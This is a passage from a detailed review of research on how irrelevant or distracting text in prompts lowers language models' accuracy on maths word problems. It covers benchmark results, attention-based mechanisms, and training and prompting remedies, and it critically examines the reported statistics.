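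Larger commercial models handled spaces between the information and the question better. GPT-4o lost between 7.0 and 8.5 points on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained between 6.2 and 8.6. Claude's results are harder to use because its rows for the adding task and the coding test are identical to the decimal, and one is probably a copy. None of the five models was a reasoning model, and all are now old.

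Du and colleagues also had Mistral copy out the relevant text and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. When the original prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. So the model could find the relevant text in the long prompt, but it used that text much better without the essays.

### Two answers in competition

Unlike blank spaces, an irrelevant fact can suggest a particular wrong answer. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, put a fact in front of an unrelated sentence that the model had to complete. One sentence was about the original language of a work called *A Secret*. Llama 3 8B completed it with "French", but when the prompt began with the fact that Honda produces the Honda Civic, it answered "Japanese".

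Across 39 kinds of fact, the irrelevant sentences lowered Llama's accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but they changed 38.3% of its answers. Accuracy fell by only 4.1 points because answers that became right offset some that became wrong, and changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues examined 500 candidate answers that appeared only when the irrelevant sentence was present. In 71.0% of them, the model had combined something from that sentence with the type of answer the question called for. For example, if the sentence mentioned Honda and the question asked for a language, the model could link Honda to Japan and arrive at "Japanese". Similarly, people given the chips problem added prices that fitted a question about spending.

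The researchers then tracked how the answer develops across layers by converting the model's internal state at each layer into its highest-ranked word. In one example, Llama's top word was "languages" in the middle layers, then "English", and became "Japanese" only at the very end. Generally, the answer suggested by the irrelevant fact and the answer suggested by the question both grew stronger in the middle layers, and which one ended up stronger was mostly determined between layers 17 and 24.

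To test whether attention was responsible, Cheng and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the irrelevant fact in layers 17 and 24 only. Of 1,000 answers that had followed the irrelevant fact, 465 switched to an answer based on the question. When they blocked attention to the question instead, 225 of another 1,000 answers switched from following the question to following the irrelevant fact. Blocking the irrelevant fact in layers 17 and 24 lowered the average probability of the irrelevant answer by 12.4 points, compared with 4.5 points for two layers picked at random.

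This is direct evidence that irrelevant text affects answers through attention. But more than half of the answers didn't switch, so the text must also affect them in other ways. The models were base models, trained to continue text but not further trained to answer questions. They wrote no working and got fewer than half of the facts right even without distraction. A fact that a model barely retains is probably easier to displace than the product of 4 and 12. Size alone doesn't seem to help, since the irrelevant sentence determined about 24% of answers in Llama 3 70B and about 25% in the 8B model.

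*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports a more general effect, called contextual entrainment. Models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one, though the size of the increase also depends on meaning. Switching off certain attention heads greatly weakened the effect and brought the output closer to what the model would have written without the distracting text.

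Researchers haven't settled how general those heads are. The original work found largely different sets of heads for different kinds of fact, with some overlap. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines that overlap and proposes a mixed account instead of many separate circuits. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the smallest set of heads whose removal stops a similar effect for whole sentences, and examines whether removing the same set also works for other kinds of fact.

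Entrainment might also help explain why revision tends to confirm a first answer. Once a trace on the pencil problem contains "34", that number should become more likely to appear again, including in the re-check. This extrapolates from short prompts to long traces, where other factors can also favor different numbers.

### Deleting one word at a time

Jiang and colleagues looked for the influence of individual words. They had four models (Qwen 3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion) answer questions with brief working. For each word of the working, they deleted one earlier word, left everything else in place and recomputed the model's prediction. If the most likely next word changed, they called the deleted word a pivot word. They then showed the same model the passage and asked whether deleting that word would change the next one.

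Across three sets of questions, the Qwen models answered no for 31.3% to 79.7% of pivot words, and the Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models largely do not know which words steer their reasoning.

Those rates alone can't establish this, because the researchers asked only about words whose deletion changed the prediction. A model that always answered yes would have a perfect denial rate of 0%, while one that always answered no would have a rate of 100%, despite being right about the many words that make no difference. Measuring how well a model can predict its own behaviour also requires asking about those words.

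A changed prediction may also reflect only a small shift in probabilities. In the paper's main example, the model has written "While they are not a", and its most likely next word is "complete", at 14.4%, followed by "significant", at 12.1%. Deleting the word "and", 17 words earlier, lowers "complete" to 8.5% and puts "significant" first. When two candidates are this close, almost any change could reverse their order, so it seems quite sensible for the model to answer that "and" doesn't matter. Three of the paper's authors checked 150 pivot words that Qwen 3.5 4B had labeled unimportant, and agreed that 87% were superfluous to the reasoning.

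### Suppressing one word of the prompt

Small changes can still add up over a whole solution, so Jiang and colleagues ran a second test on words in the prompt. They measured how much deleting each word changed the probability of the model's whole response. They then went through the words from most to least influential until the model judged one to be unneeded. They set that word's value to zero, along with the numbers that determine its attention score, and had the model answer again. The word kept its position in the prompt and some of its attention weight, but it no longer contributed anything directly.

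These are the results on GSM8K. The second column shows how many influential prompt words each model labeled unneeded. The last column gives the average over five runs of the same comparison on 300 problems, with some randomness in the output.

| Model | Influential words called unneeded | Accuracy before | After | Gain | Gain with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 30.0% of 293 | 72.3 | 81.2 | 8.9 | 5.5 |
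| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.5% of 174 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.7% of 102 | 86.5 | 87.8 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.1% of 158 | 91.6 | 93.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The gain of 8.9 points is the largest of 20 results, from four models on five tests. Each model's average gain across the tests was between 1.1 and 3.9 points. Gemma 3 12B's results suggest that the measurements are noisy. The method found a word to suppress in only 15.9% of its GSM8K problems, so a real gain of 3.5 points would mean that the method had corrected, on balance, more than a fifth of the answers to those problems.

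Some of the improvement doesn't depend on finding an influential word. For Qwen 3.5 4B, suppressing a random unneeded word raised accuracy by 3.3 points, and suppressing the least influential one raised it by 2.2. Even without suppression, the model got many problems wrong on some attempts and right on others. When it tried each problem five times with random sampling, at least one attempt was right for 90.8% of the problems. Five attempts that each suppressed a different unneeded word did only slightly better, at 92.1%.

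Another doubt is that some of the words came from the instructions around the problem, though most were connectives, pronouns and the like. "Sentences" and "final" were among the most common of these instruction words, and "concise" and "short" also appeared. If the instructions asked for brief working, weakening them might have let the model reason more fully, which would raise accuracy without reducing distraction. Qwen 3.5 4B took no longer to produce its second response than its first in a timing test, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but the test covered only five problems.

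Nobody had added irrelevant text to these problems, so the gains aren't reductions in the accuracy lost to such text. The method would probably also miss a plausible distractor. The prompt for judging each word says that numbers and quantities almost always matter, that common words are almost always filler, and that a word counts as needed if the response used it in a calculation. A model that had subtracted the five short pencils would therefore have to call "five" needed, and the method would leave that word alone.

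The model's judgement is more useful for choosing which words to suppress than the paper's title suggests. When Jiang and colleagues suppressed the most influential word without first asking the model about it, Qwen 3.5 4B's score fell from 72.3% to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number it needed. When they asked first, the score rose instead. The judgement helped even though the prompt was leading and the model often fails to predict the effect of deleting a word.

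### How models recover from damaged prompts

Models can also withstand a good deal of irrelevant or damaged text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) altered questions on science, common sense and short passages by deleting words, replacing them with common words such as "the", scrambling their spelling, or inserting unrelated sentences. For example, they inserted "Dolphins jump water. Monkeys climb." into the middle of a question about which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands together.

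The tests covered five models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Deleting and replacing words did the most harm, and inserting sentences did the least. The inserted sentences closely resemble the fact about cats, which had no measurable effect on DeepSeek-R1 either. The models could write at most 32 tokens, so they didn't withstand these sentences by noticing and rejecting them in a long chain of reasoning.

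To see where in the model this happens, Garg and Beck ran a damaged prompt and, at one layer, replaced part of the model's internal state with the state from the undamaged prompt. In the early layers, replacing the state at the damaged words changed the prediction most. In later layers, replacing it at the undamaged words had more effect, and finally at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. They also trained a small ten-layer model on number sequences. In its first layer, the effect per position was about 20 times as large at damaged numbers as at undamaged ones, but by the fourth or fifth layer it was larger at the undamaged ones.

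Garg and Beck describe this as repair. The measurements show that information moves away from the damaged words, but harmful information could move in the same way. In Llama 3, the fact about Honda also reached the final position in the middle layers, where it helped produce the wrong answer. The replacement test needs two prompts with the same number of tokens, so it left out inserted sentences and doesn't show how a model withstands one, such as a remark about dolphins.

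This movement of information suggests one way a model's re-check differs from a person's. Someone who rereads a problem can interpret each sentence afresh. In these models, each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so nothing the model writes later can change its internal states for the prompt. A re-check can use those states differently, but if irrelevant text has already affected them, they stay affected. A cat fact at the end of the prompt can't alter the states for the problem before it, whereas 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare at the beginning can alter all of them. The model can work around this by writing the problem out again in its trace, although the irrelevant text will still be in the context.

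Recognising that a prompt contains something odd is also different from answering it correctly. Garg and Beck trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states and scored them on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Classifiers trained to distinguish damaged prompts from undamaged ones averaged between about 0.96 and 1. Those trained to predict from the first layer whether the model would answer wrongly averaged only 0.78. Even that score may be inflated, because the prompts had different amounts of damage and heavier damage causes more errors.

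A model can give a wrong answer even when its internal state clearly indicates that something is wrong with the prompt. Rodionov and colleagues found a similar pattern in written reasoning. Qwen3-32B wrote that the play was irrelevant but still checked its work less.

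## Training experiments and other remedies

A model may give weight to an irrelevant number because the numbers in its training problems nearly always mattered. Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cutting Through the Noise* that problems in existing maths collections typically contain few quantities, and that those bear directly on the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected the same of the training data of the models that subtracted the small kiwis. If this is the cause, training a model on problems with irrelevant facts should make it lose much less accuracy to them, so such training also tests the explanation.

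### What an outcome reward can teach

An outcome reward penalises a model for using an irrelevant number only if doing so changes the answer. Suppose the pencil problem appears in training with the sentence about the five shorter pencils. If the model subtracts them and answers 34, it gets no reward, but if it calculates the number of ordinary-length pencils (43), doesn't use the result and answers 39, it gets the full reward. The reward can therefore teach a model to keep irrelevant numbers out of its answers but not out of its working, and only if the training problems contain such numbers.

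Even then, the model may be slow to learn to ignore spare numbers, because a group of solutions that are all wrong provides no training signal. With groups of 16, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, a model that ignores the short pencils in only 2% of its attempts would get at least one solution right with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%.

An outcome reward also doesn't ensure that a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its reasoning traces short at successive points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. If that probability is already settled after a few words, the rest of the trace has little influence. Training reduced the trace's influence on the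 answer in 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle, and after training the trace had almost no influence in 18. A re-check in such a trace could hardly correct a wrong answer, because the answer is in effect already fixed.

These puzzles included no irrelevant text, and the result doesn't apply equally to all of them. The trace's influence reliably grew on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so the trace may matter more on problems that the model can't solve immediately. Yu and colleagues also increased this influence, either by training on a few good traces beforehand or by rewarding influence directly. Lee and colleagues took the same approach when they gave an extra reward for picking out useful information.

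### A problem as a graph

Testing the explanation requires spare facts that are certainly irrelevant, which the dispute over the kiwis showed to be hard to write. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, avoid the difficulty by generating each problem from a graph. They call the resulting test GSM-DC. The program builds a problem in four steps:

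1. It creates a set of quantities and draws an arrow from each quantity to any other that depends on it, without ever forming a loop.
2. It picks out the chain of quantities that leads to the answer, called the solution path.
3. It adds distractors, which are quantities off the path. Arrows can run from the path to a distractor, but never back.
4. It turns each quantity into a sentence from a template and shuffles the sentences.

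One of the published problems has five quantities. All its arithmetic is modulo 5, meaning it keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so 4 × 4 = 16 becomes 1.

| Quantity | What the problem states | Value | On the path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: T&T supermarkets, Arts Campus | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| B: Zion markets, Science Park | A + 1 | 4 | Yes |
| C: meat markets, Arts Campus | 4 × B | 1 | Yes (the answer) |
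| D: seafood supermarkets, Arts Campus | A + B + C | 3 | No |
| E: T&T supermarkets, Engineering Campus | 4 | 4 | No |

The solution path is A → B → C. D depends on C, but C doesn't depend on D, so deleting the sentence about seafood can't change the number of meat markets. E isn't connected to anything. Unlike in the small kiwis example, readers have no everyday reason to take either sentence as a hint about meat markets, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain errors here.

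Another program reads the model's solution and gives three scores. Path accuracy requires the solution to include every dependency on the path and no quantities outside it. Step accuracy also requires every equation to be correct. Answer accuracy depends only on the final number.

If a solution works out D along the way and then correctly answers 1, its answer is scored as correct but its path is not. Path accuracy therefore counts some harmless extra work as distraction. Answer accuracy can miss distraction, because the answer is always between 0 and 4 and a guess would often be right.

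### More distractors and longer paths

Yang and colleagues tested six models, including xAI's Grok 3 Beta and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen distractors. None of the six is a reasoning model, and the paper leaves models such as DeepSeek-R1 to future work. On five-step problems, Grok's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Both models lost 24 percentage points, so the paper's description of GPT-4.1's decline as steeper is true only relative to each model's starting accuracy.

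The scores with a single distractor are strikingly low for school arithmetic, partly because the problems use arithmetic modulo 5. In one printed failure, GPT-4o-mini chose all the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0 instead of 4. The experiment also had no condition without distractors, so it shows how errors increase as distractors are added but not how many errors the first one causes.

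The paper describes that growth with a power law. For $m$ distractors, the error rate is roughly

$$E(m) \propto m^{\delta}$$

and for Grok the exponent $\delta$ rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to about 0.49 on five-step ones. An exponent of 0.49 would mean that going from 1 distractor to 15 multiplies the error rate by 15^0.49, or about 3.8. But Grok's error rate in step accuracy started at 57% and couldn't have risen 3.8 times. It rose to 81%, a factor of 1.4. The exponent must describe some other score on which errors start much lower, perhaps the final answer.

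A larger loss of accuracy on longer problems wouldn't be surprising even if distractors did no more harm per step. Suppose they raise the risk of a slip at each step from 2% to 5%. The error rate would rise from 4.0% to 9.8% with two steps, and from 9.6% to 22.6% with five, so the loss in points would more than double. The ratio between the error rates with and without distractors would hardly change, so a reliable exponent that grew with depth would show that more than this accumulation of slips was involved.

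### Training one model with and without distractors

The training experiment is the most direct test of the explanation. Yang and colleagues took Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and trained separate copies on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. The copies differed in how many distractors the problems contained. These are their step accuracies on new problems of the same length, in percent:

| Distractors in training | Test without distractors | Test with distractors | Cost |
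|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.95 | 35.91 | 46.04 |
| Few | 67.33 | 64.79 | 2.54 |
| Moderate | 69.39 | 65.79 | 3.60 |
| Many | 82.30 | 77.95 | 4.35 |
| Mixed | 78.09 | 73.23 | 4.86 |

The model trained without distractors lost 46 points when problems contained them, while those trained with any amount of distractors lost 5 or fewer. This is strong evidence that training data can produce the weakness and largely remove it, at least within one family of artificial problems. The model trained on many distractors also did as well as any other on problems without distractors, so it hadn't started to ignore facts it needed.

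The paper also concludes that hard distractors make the best training, but this claim has less support. The model trained on many distractors beat the one trained on few by 13 points when the test included distractors, but it also won by 15 points when the test had none. Most of its advantage must therefore come from something other than resisting distraction. The problems with "few" distractors contained none beyond ten steps, so they should have been nearly as good for training as the clean ones, and the gap may only mean that one training run went better than another.

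Distractors seem to cause arithmetic errors as well as wrong choices of quantities. Among solutions that followed the right path, about one in eight from the model trained without distractors contained a wrong equation, compared with one in fifty from the model trained on the mixture. In Shi and colleagues' soap problem, a model also left out the irrelevant number but still got the answer wrong. The comparison between the two trained models would be more convincing with the same figures for problems without distractors.

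The GSM-DC training has two limits as a test of reasoning models. The model learned by imitating finished solutions that contained only the needed quantities, without an outcome reward. The test problems also used the same templates as the training problems, so a model could learn the layout of GSM-DC instead of a general sense of relevance. In other experiments, training on CatAttack's sentences reportedly left models vulnerable to new ones, and training Olmo 3 on examples that began with irrelevant text restored the length of its reasoning but not much of its accuracy.

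### Judging each step as the model writes it

Yang and colleagues also tried to keep the model from starting down a wrong path. At each step the model proposed several continuations, a second model (a process reward model) scored each unfinished solution, and the search kept only the highest-scoring ones. The second model was trained on solutions labeled by a program, which marked the steps before the first mistake as right and the rest as wrong. Defining an unneeded quantity counted as a mistake, so the scores directly favor relevant quantities, unlike an outcome reward.

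The search helped most on problems longer than any in training, where it added between 2.6 and 6.3 points. On problems of familiar length, the model trained without distractors had by far the most room to improve, but its score rose only from 35.9% to 36.4%. A search can only choose among the continuations that the model proposes, so if nearly all of them bring in a distractor, even accurate scoring may not find a better one. That would be consistent with a habit learned in training. It would also limit self-revision, because the same model has to propose the correction.

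The judge may not have been very good, though. It learned from the solutions of a model already trained on these problems, and the weakest solver's solutions may look different. Its training labels also contain at least one error. In the paper's example of a faulty solution, the first step marked wrong defines a quantity that the answer needs, but the actual mistake comes two definitions later, where the solution uses that quantity in place of another with the same value.

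### Solutions that compute only what is needed

GSM-DC changed the problems and kept the solutions short. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) changed the solutions instead. They trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on problems from iGSM, the earlier generator that GSM-DC takes its templates from. Many of these problems already contained facts that the question didn't need. One set of training traces computed only the needed quantities. Another computed every quantity in the problem, in a random order except that each quantity came after the ones it depended on.

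In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh. Each estuary has 2 walruses. The question is how many organs the salt marsh has, so the walruses are irrelevant. A minimal trace omits them, while an exhaustive one includes their number before continuing.

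On problems that took 15 operations, the model trained on minimal traces left out everything unnecessary 99.9% of the time. The model trained on exhaustive traces did so on 40.2% of the problems, but 37.8% of all the problems had nothing to leave out. On the other problems, it left out everything unnecessary only about 4% of the time. When one in ten training traces was minimal, that rate rose to about 58%.

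So training on problems with irrelevant facts doesn't by itself teach a model to leave those facts out of its reasoning. Both models saw the same kinds of problems but behaved differently because their example solutions differed. Rewarding only correct final answers would not favor one kind of solution over the other, since a solution that works through every fact can also reach the right answer. But noting the number of walruses does no harm if the model never uses it, so these figures describe what the models wrote, not how many answers they got wrong.

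The model trained on minimal traces also handled far more irrelevant material. Puduppully and colleagues expanded the problems until a ten-operation problem typically contained 11 sentences that the question didn't need. Accuracy was 100.0%, and only 0.4% of the correct traces included an unneeded quantity. Standard attention gives every token some weight, but even a tiny model can evidently ignore irrelevant sentences if its training has prepared it for them.

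On 20-operation problems, accuracy was 84.5% in the standard version and 67.6% in the widened version, which had about six irrelevant sentences instead of one. That gap is harder to interpret because the widened problems also had a larger structure than any in training, and because two runs of the same training recipe differed by about ten points on the hardest problems.

The model's apparent skill at leaving out unneeded quantities came partly from how the questions were posed. In training, the question always asked for the last quantity in the chain, which no other quantity depended on. When the researchers asked about an earlier quantity in a widened 20-operation problem, the share of correct traces with unneeded work rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Across the re-asked problems, at least 89% of the extra quantities were steps toward answering the old question. Puduppully and colleagues conclude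 that the model fails this test of avoiding unneeded work. That seems too harsh, since about nine in ten traces still contained none. The model mostly followed the new question but sometimes continued toward the last quantity, as it had in training, much as a habit of using every number would lead it to do.

Their main finding is that a model can reach the correct answer through an invalid trace. They gave the model trained on minimal traces problems with 23 operations, longer than any in its training. Of its correct answers, 31.6% came with an invalid trace. None of those traces failed because of a wrong calculation. Just over half passed every check of form and arithmetic, and almost all of these failed because some step used the wrong quantity. In the salt marsh, for example, a trace might add the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands and still reach the correct answer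 because both are 21. Rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal the error, and an outcome reward would give the trace full credit.

### Fine-tuning on everyday problems

Earlier attempts to train models on more natural wording produced smaller gains. Anantheswaran and colleagues added irrelevant quantities to existing word problems and called the collection PROBLEMATHIC. In one test problem, the model must work out how many packages of sweets Louis ate, given that he ate 54 sweets and they come in packages of 6. The irrelevant addition is that the sweets have an acidity of 3%. The models they tested lost about 26% of their accuracy on average, and fine-tuning some smaller models on altered problems raised accuracy by about 8%.

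The 26% is a relative drop, equal to about 21 percentage points across the twelve models in the results, while the 8% is a gain in percentage points from fine-tuning on altered problems rather than ordinary ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary problems is the right control because any practice on word problems might help. Across all five fine-tuned models, the average gain was 5.9 points on the simple problems and 5.5 on the complex ones. The test sets were small, so the 8.2-point gain for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the simple problems amounts to about five more correct answers.

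The explanation from training predicts a gain, but another result fits it poorly. When the researchers trained the models on ordinary and altered problems together, the average gain shrank to 2.1 points on the simple problems and 0.4 on the complex ones. If the models had merely lacked experience with irrelevant numbers, the mixture should have helped them too. A similar mixture did help the small Llama on GSM-DC, where it worked almost as well as training on altered problems alone.

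The quality of the training problems may be part of the reason. A language model wrote the additions, and two of the researchers graded 310 of the resulting problems, about a tenth of them. They judged 49% of the additions to be completely irrelevant. Another 27% were closely related to the problem but didn't affect the solution, 18% revealed an intermediate result, and 6% changed the answer. The researchers removed the worst cases they found, but similar ones presumably remained among the ungraded problems. Training on these teaches a model that added numbers are sometimes useful, which is true of real problems but weakens the intended lesson.

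The two strongest models in the fine-tuning test, Qwen 2.5 14B and Phi-4, were less distractible to begin with and gained 2 to 5 points. PROBLEMATHIC tested larger models at the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the 26% figure applies to models that newer ones have long since replaced.

### Naming the irrelevant facts

Instructions can help without training. Shi and colleagues raised Codex's accuracy a little by telling it that it could ignore irrelevant information. Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, suspected that this isn't enough if the model can't identify which facts to ignore. Their method converts each statement in a problem into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It flags any statement whose list is unlike that of the question or, on average, unlike those of the other statements.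 It then has the language model check whether each flagged statement is relevant, and adds the model's answers to the prompt with an instruction to ignore the irrelevant statements.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues also had the statements judged irrelevant deleted from the problem before the model solved it. *System 2 Attention* (2023) had proposed a more general version of this, in which a model first rewrites the whole prompt without the irrelevant part and then answers from the new version. These are GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on 1,000 two-step problems and 1,000 longer ones from GSM-IC:

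| Method | Two steps | More than two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solve step by step | 87.0 | 82.0 |
| Permission to ignore irrelevant facts | 89.2 | 84.4 |
| Delete the facts judged irrelevant | 89.2 | 84.8 |
| Name the facts judged irrelevant | 92.7 | 88.6 |

Naming the irrelevant facts worked best, even though they stayed in the prompt. This suggests that irrelevant text doesn't mislead a model merely by being there. The model could usually identify irrelevant facts when asked about them one at a time, but it didn't always disregard them while solving the problem. A habit of treating every statement as useful would explain this. A reasoning model could in principle check each fact's relevance within its trace.

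However, much of the gain may have nothing to do with distraction. The method raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 7.5 points on SingleEq, which according to the paper contains no irrelevant conditions, but by only 5.7 points on the two-step GSM-IC problems. The judgements probably help as extra working, because they make the model consider what each fact contributes before it calculates. Results from the older text-davinci-003 fit this interpretation. When it had to answer the two-step problems without any other working, adding the judgements raised its score from 22.8% to 82.6%. A majority vote over ten attempts also did about as well as adding the judgements to a comparable prompt, though it took more computing.

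### The cost of deleting the wrong sentence

Deleting irrelevant sentences removes the distraction, but it did worse than naming them because the deleted sentences sometimes included facts that the problem needed. In one of the paper's examples, Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall and grows 6 inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the question is how tall Steve is in inches. The automatic comparison flagged both the sentence about Mary and the one about Steve growing. If the language model had confirmed both as irrelevant, the rewritten problem would have had an answer of 66 inches instead of the correct 72.

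If a filter deletes a needed fact, no later check that uses only the rewritten problem can catch the error, because the problem still looks complete. An irrelevant fact left in by mistake can still be questioned. Filtering helps only if it prevents more wrong answers than it causes. If irrelevant text lowers a model's accuracy by 4 percentage points, a filter that removes all of it but spoils more than 4% of the answers by deleting needed facts does more harm than good. On problems without irrelevant text, the filter has no benefit to offset its mistakes.

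The risk is small when the unwanted text is plainly about something else, like the essays from which Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the problem. When the distractors are plausible, filtering requires the same judgement that is difficult for the model. If a filter removed the officials' review of Qasim's baskets as an aside, the model would confidently answer 30 instead of the correct 27.

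Training carries a similar risk. If the answer key treats a clause like that one as irrelevant, training rewards the model for overlooking facts that matter. When relevance is unclear, as with the broken pencils, the model can keep the sentence and state its assumption.
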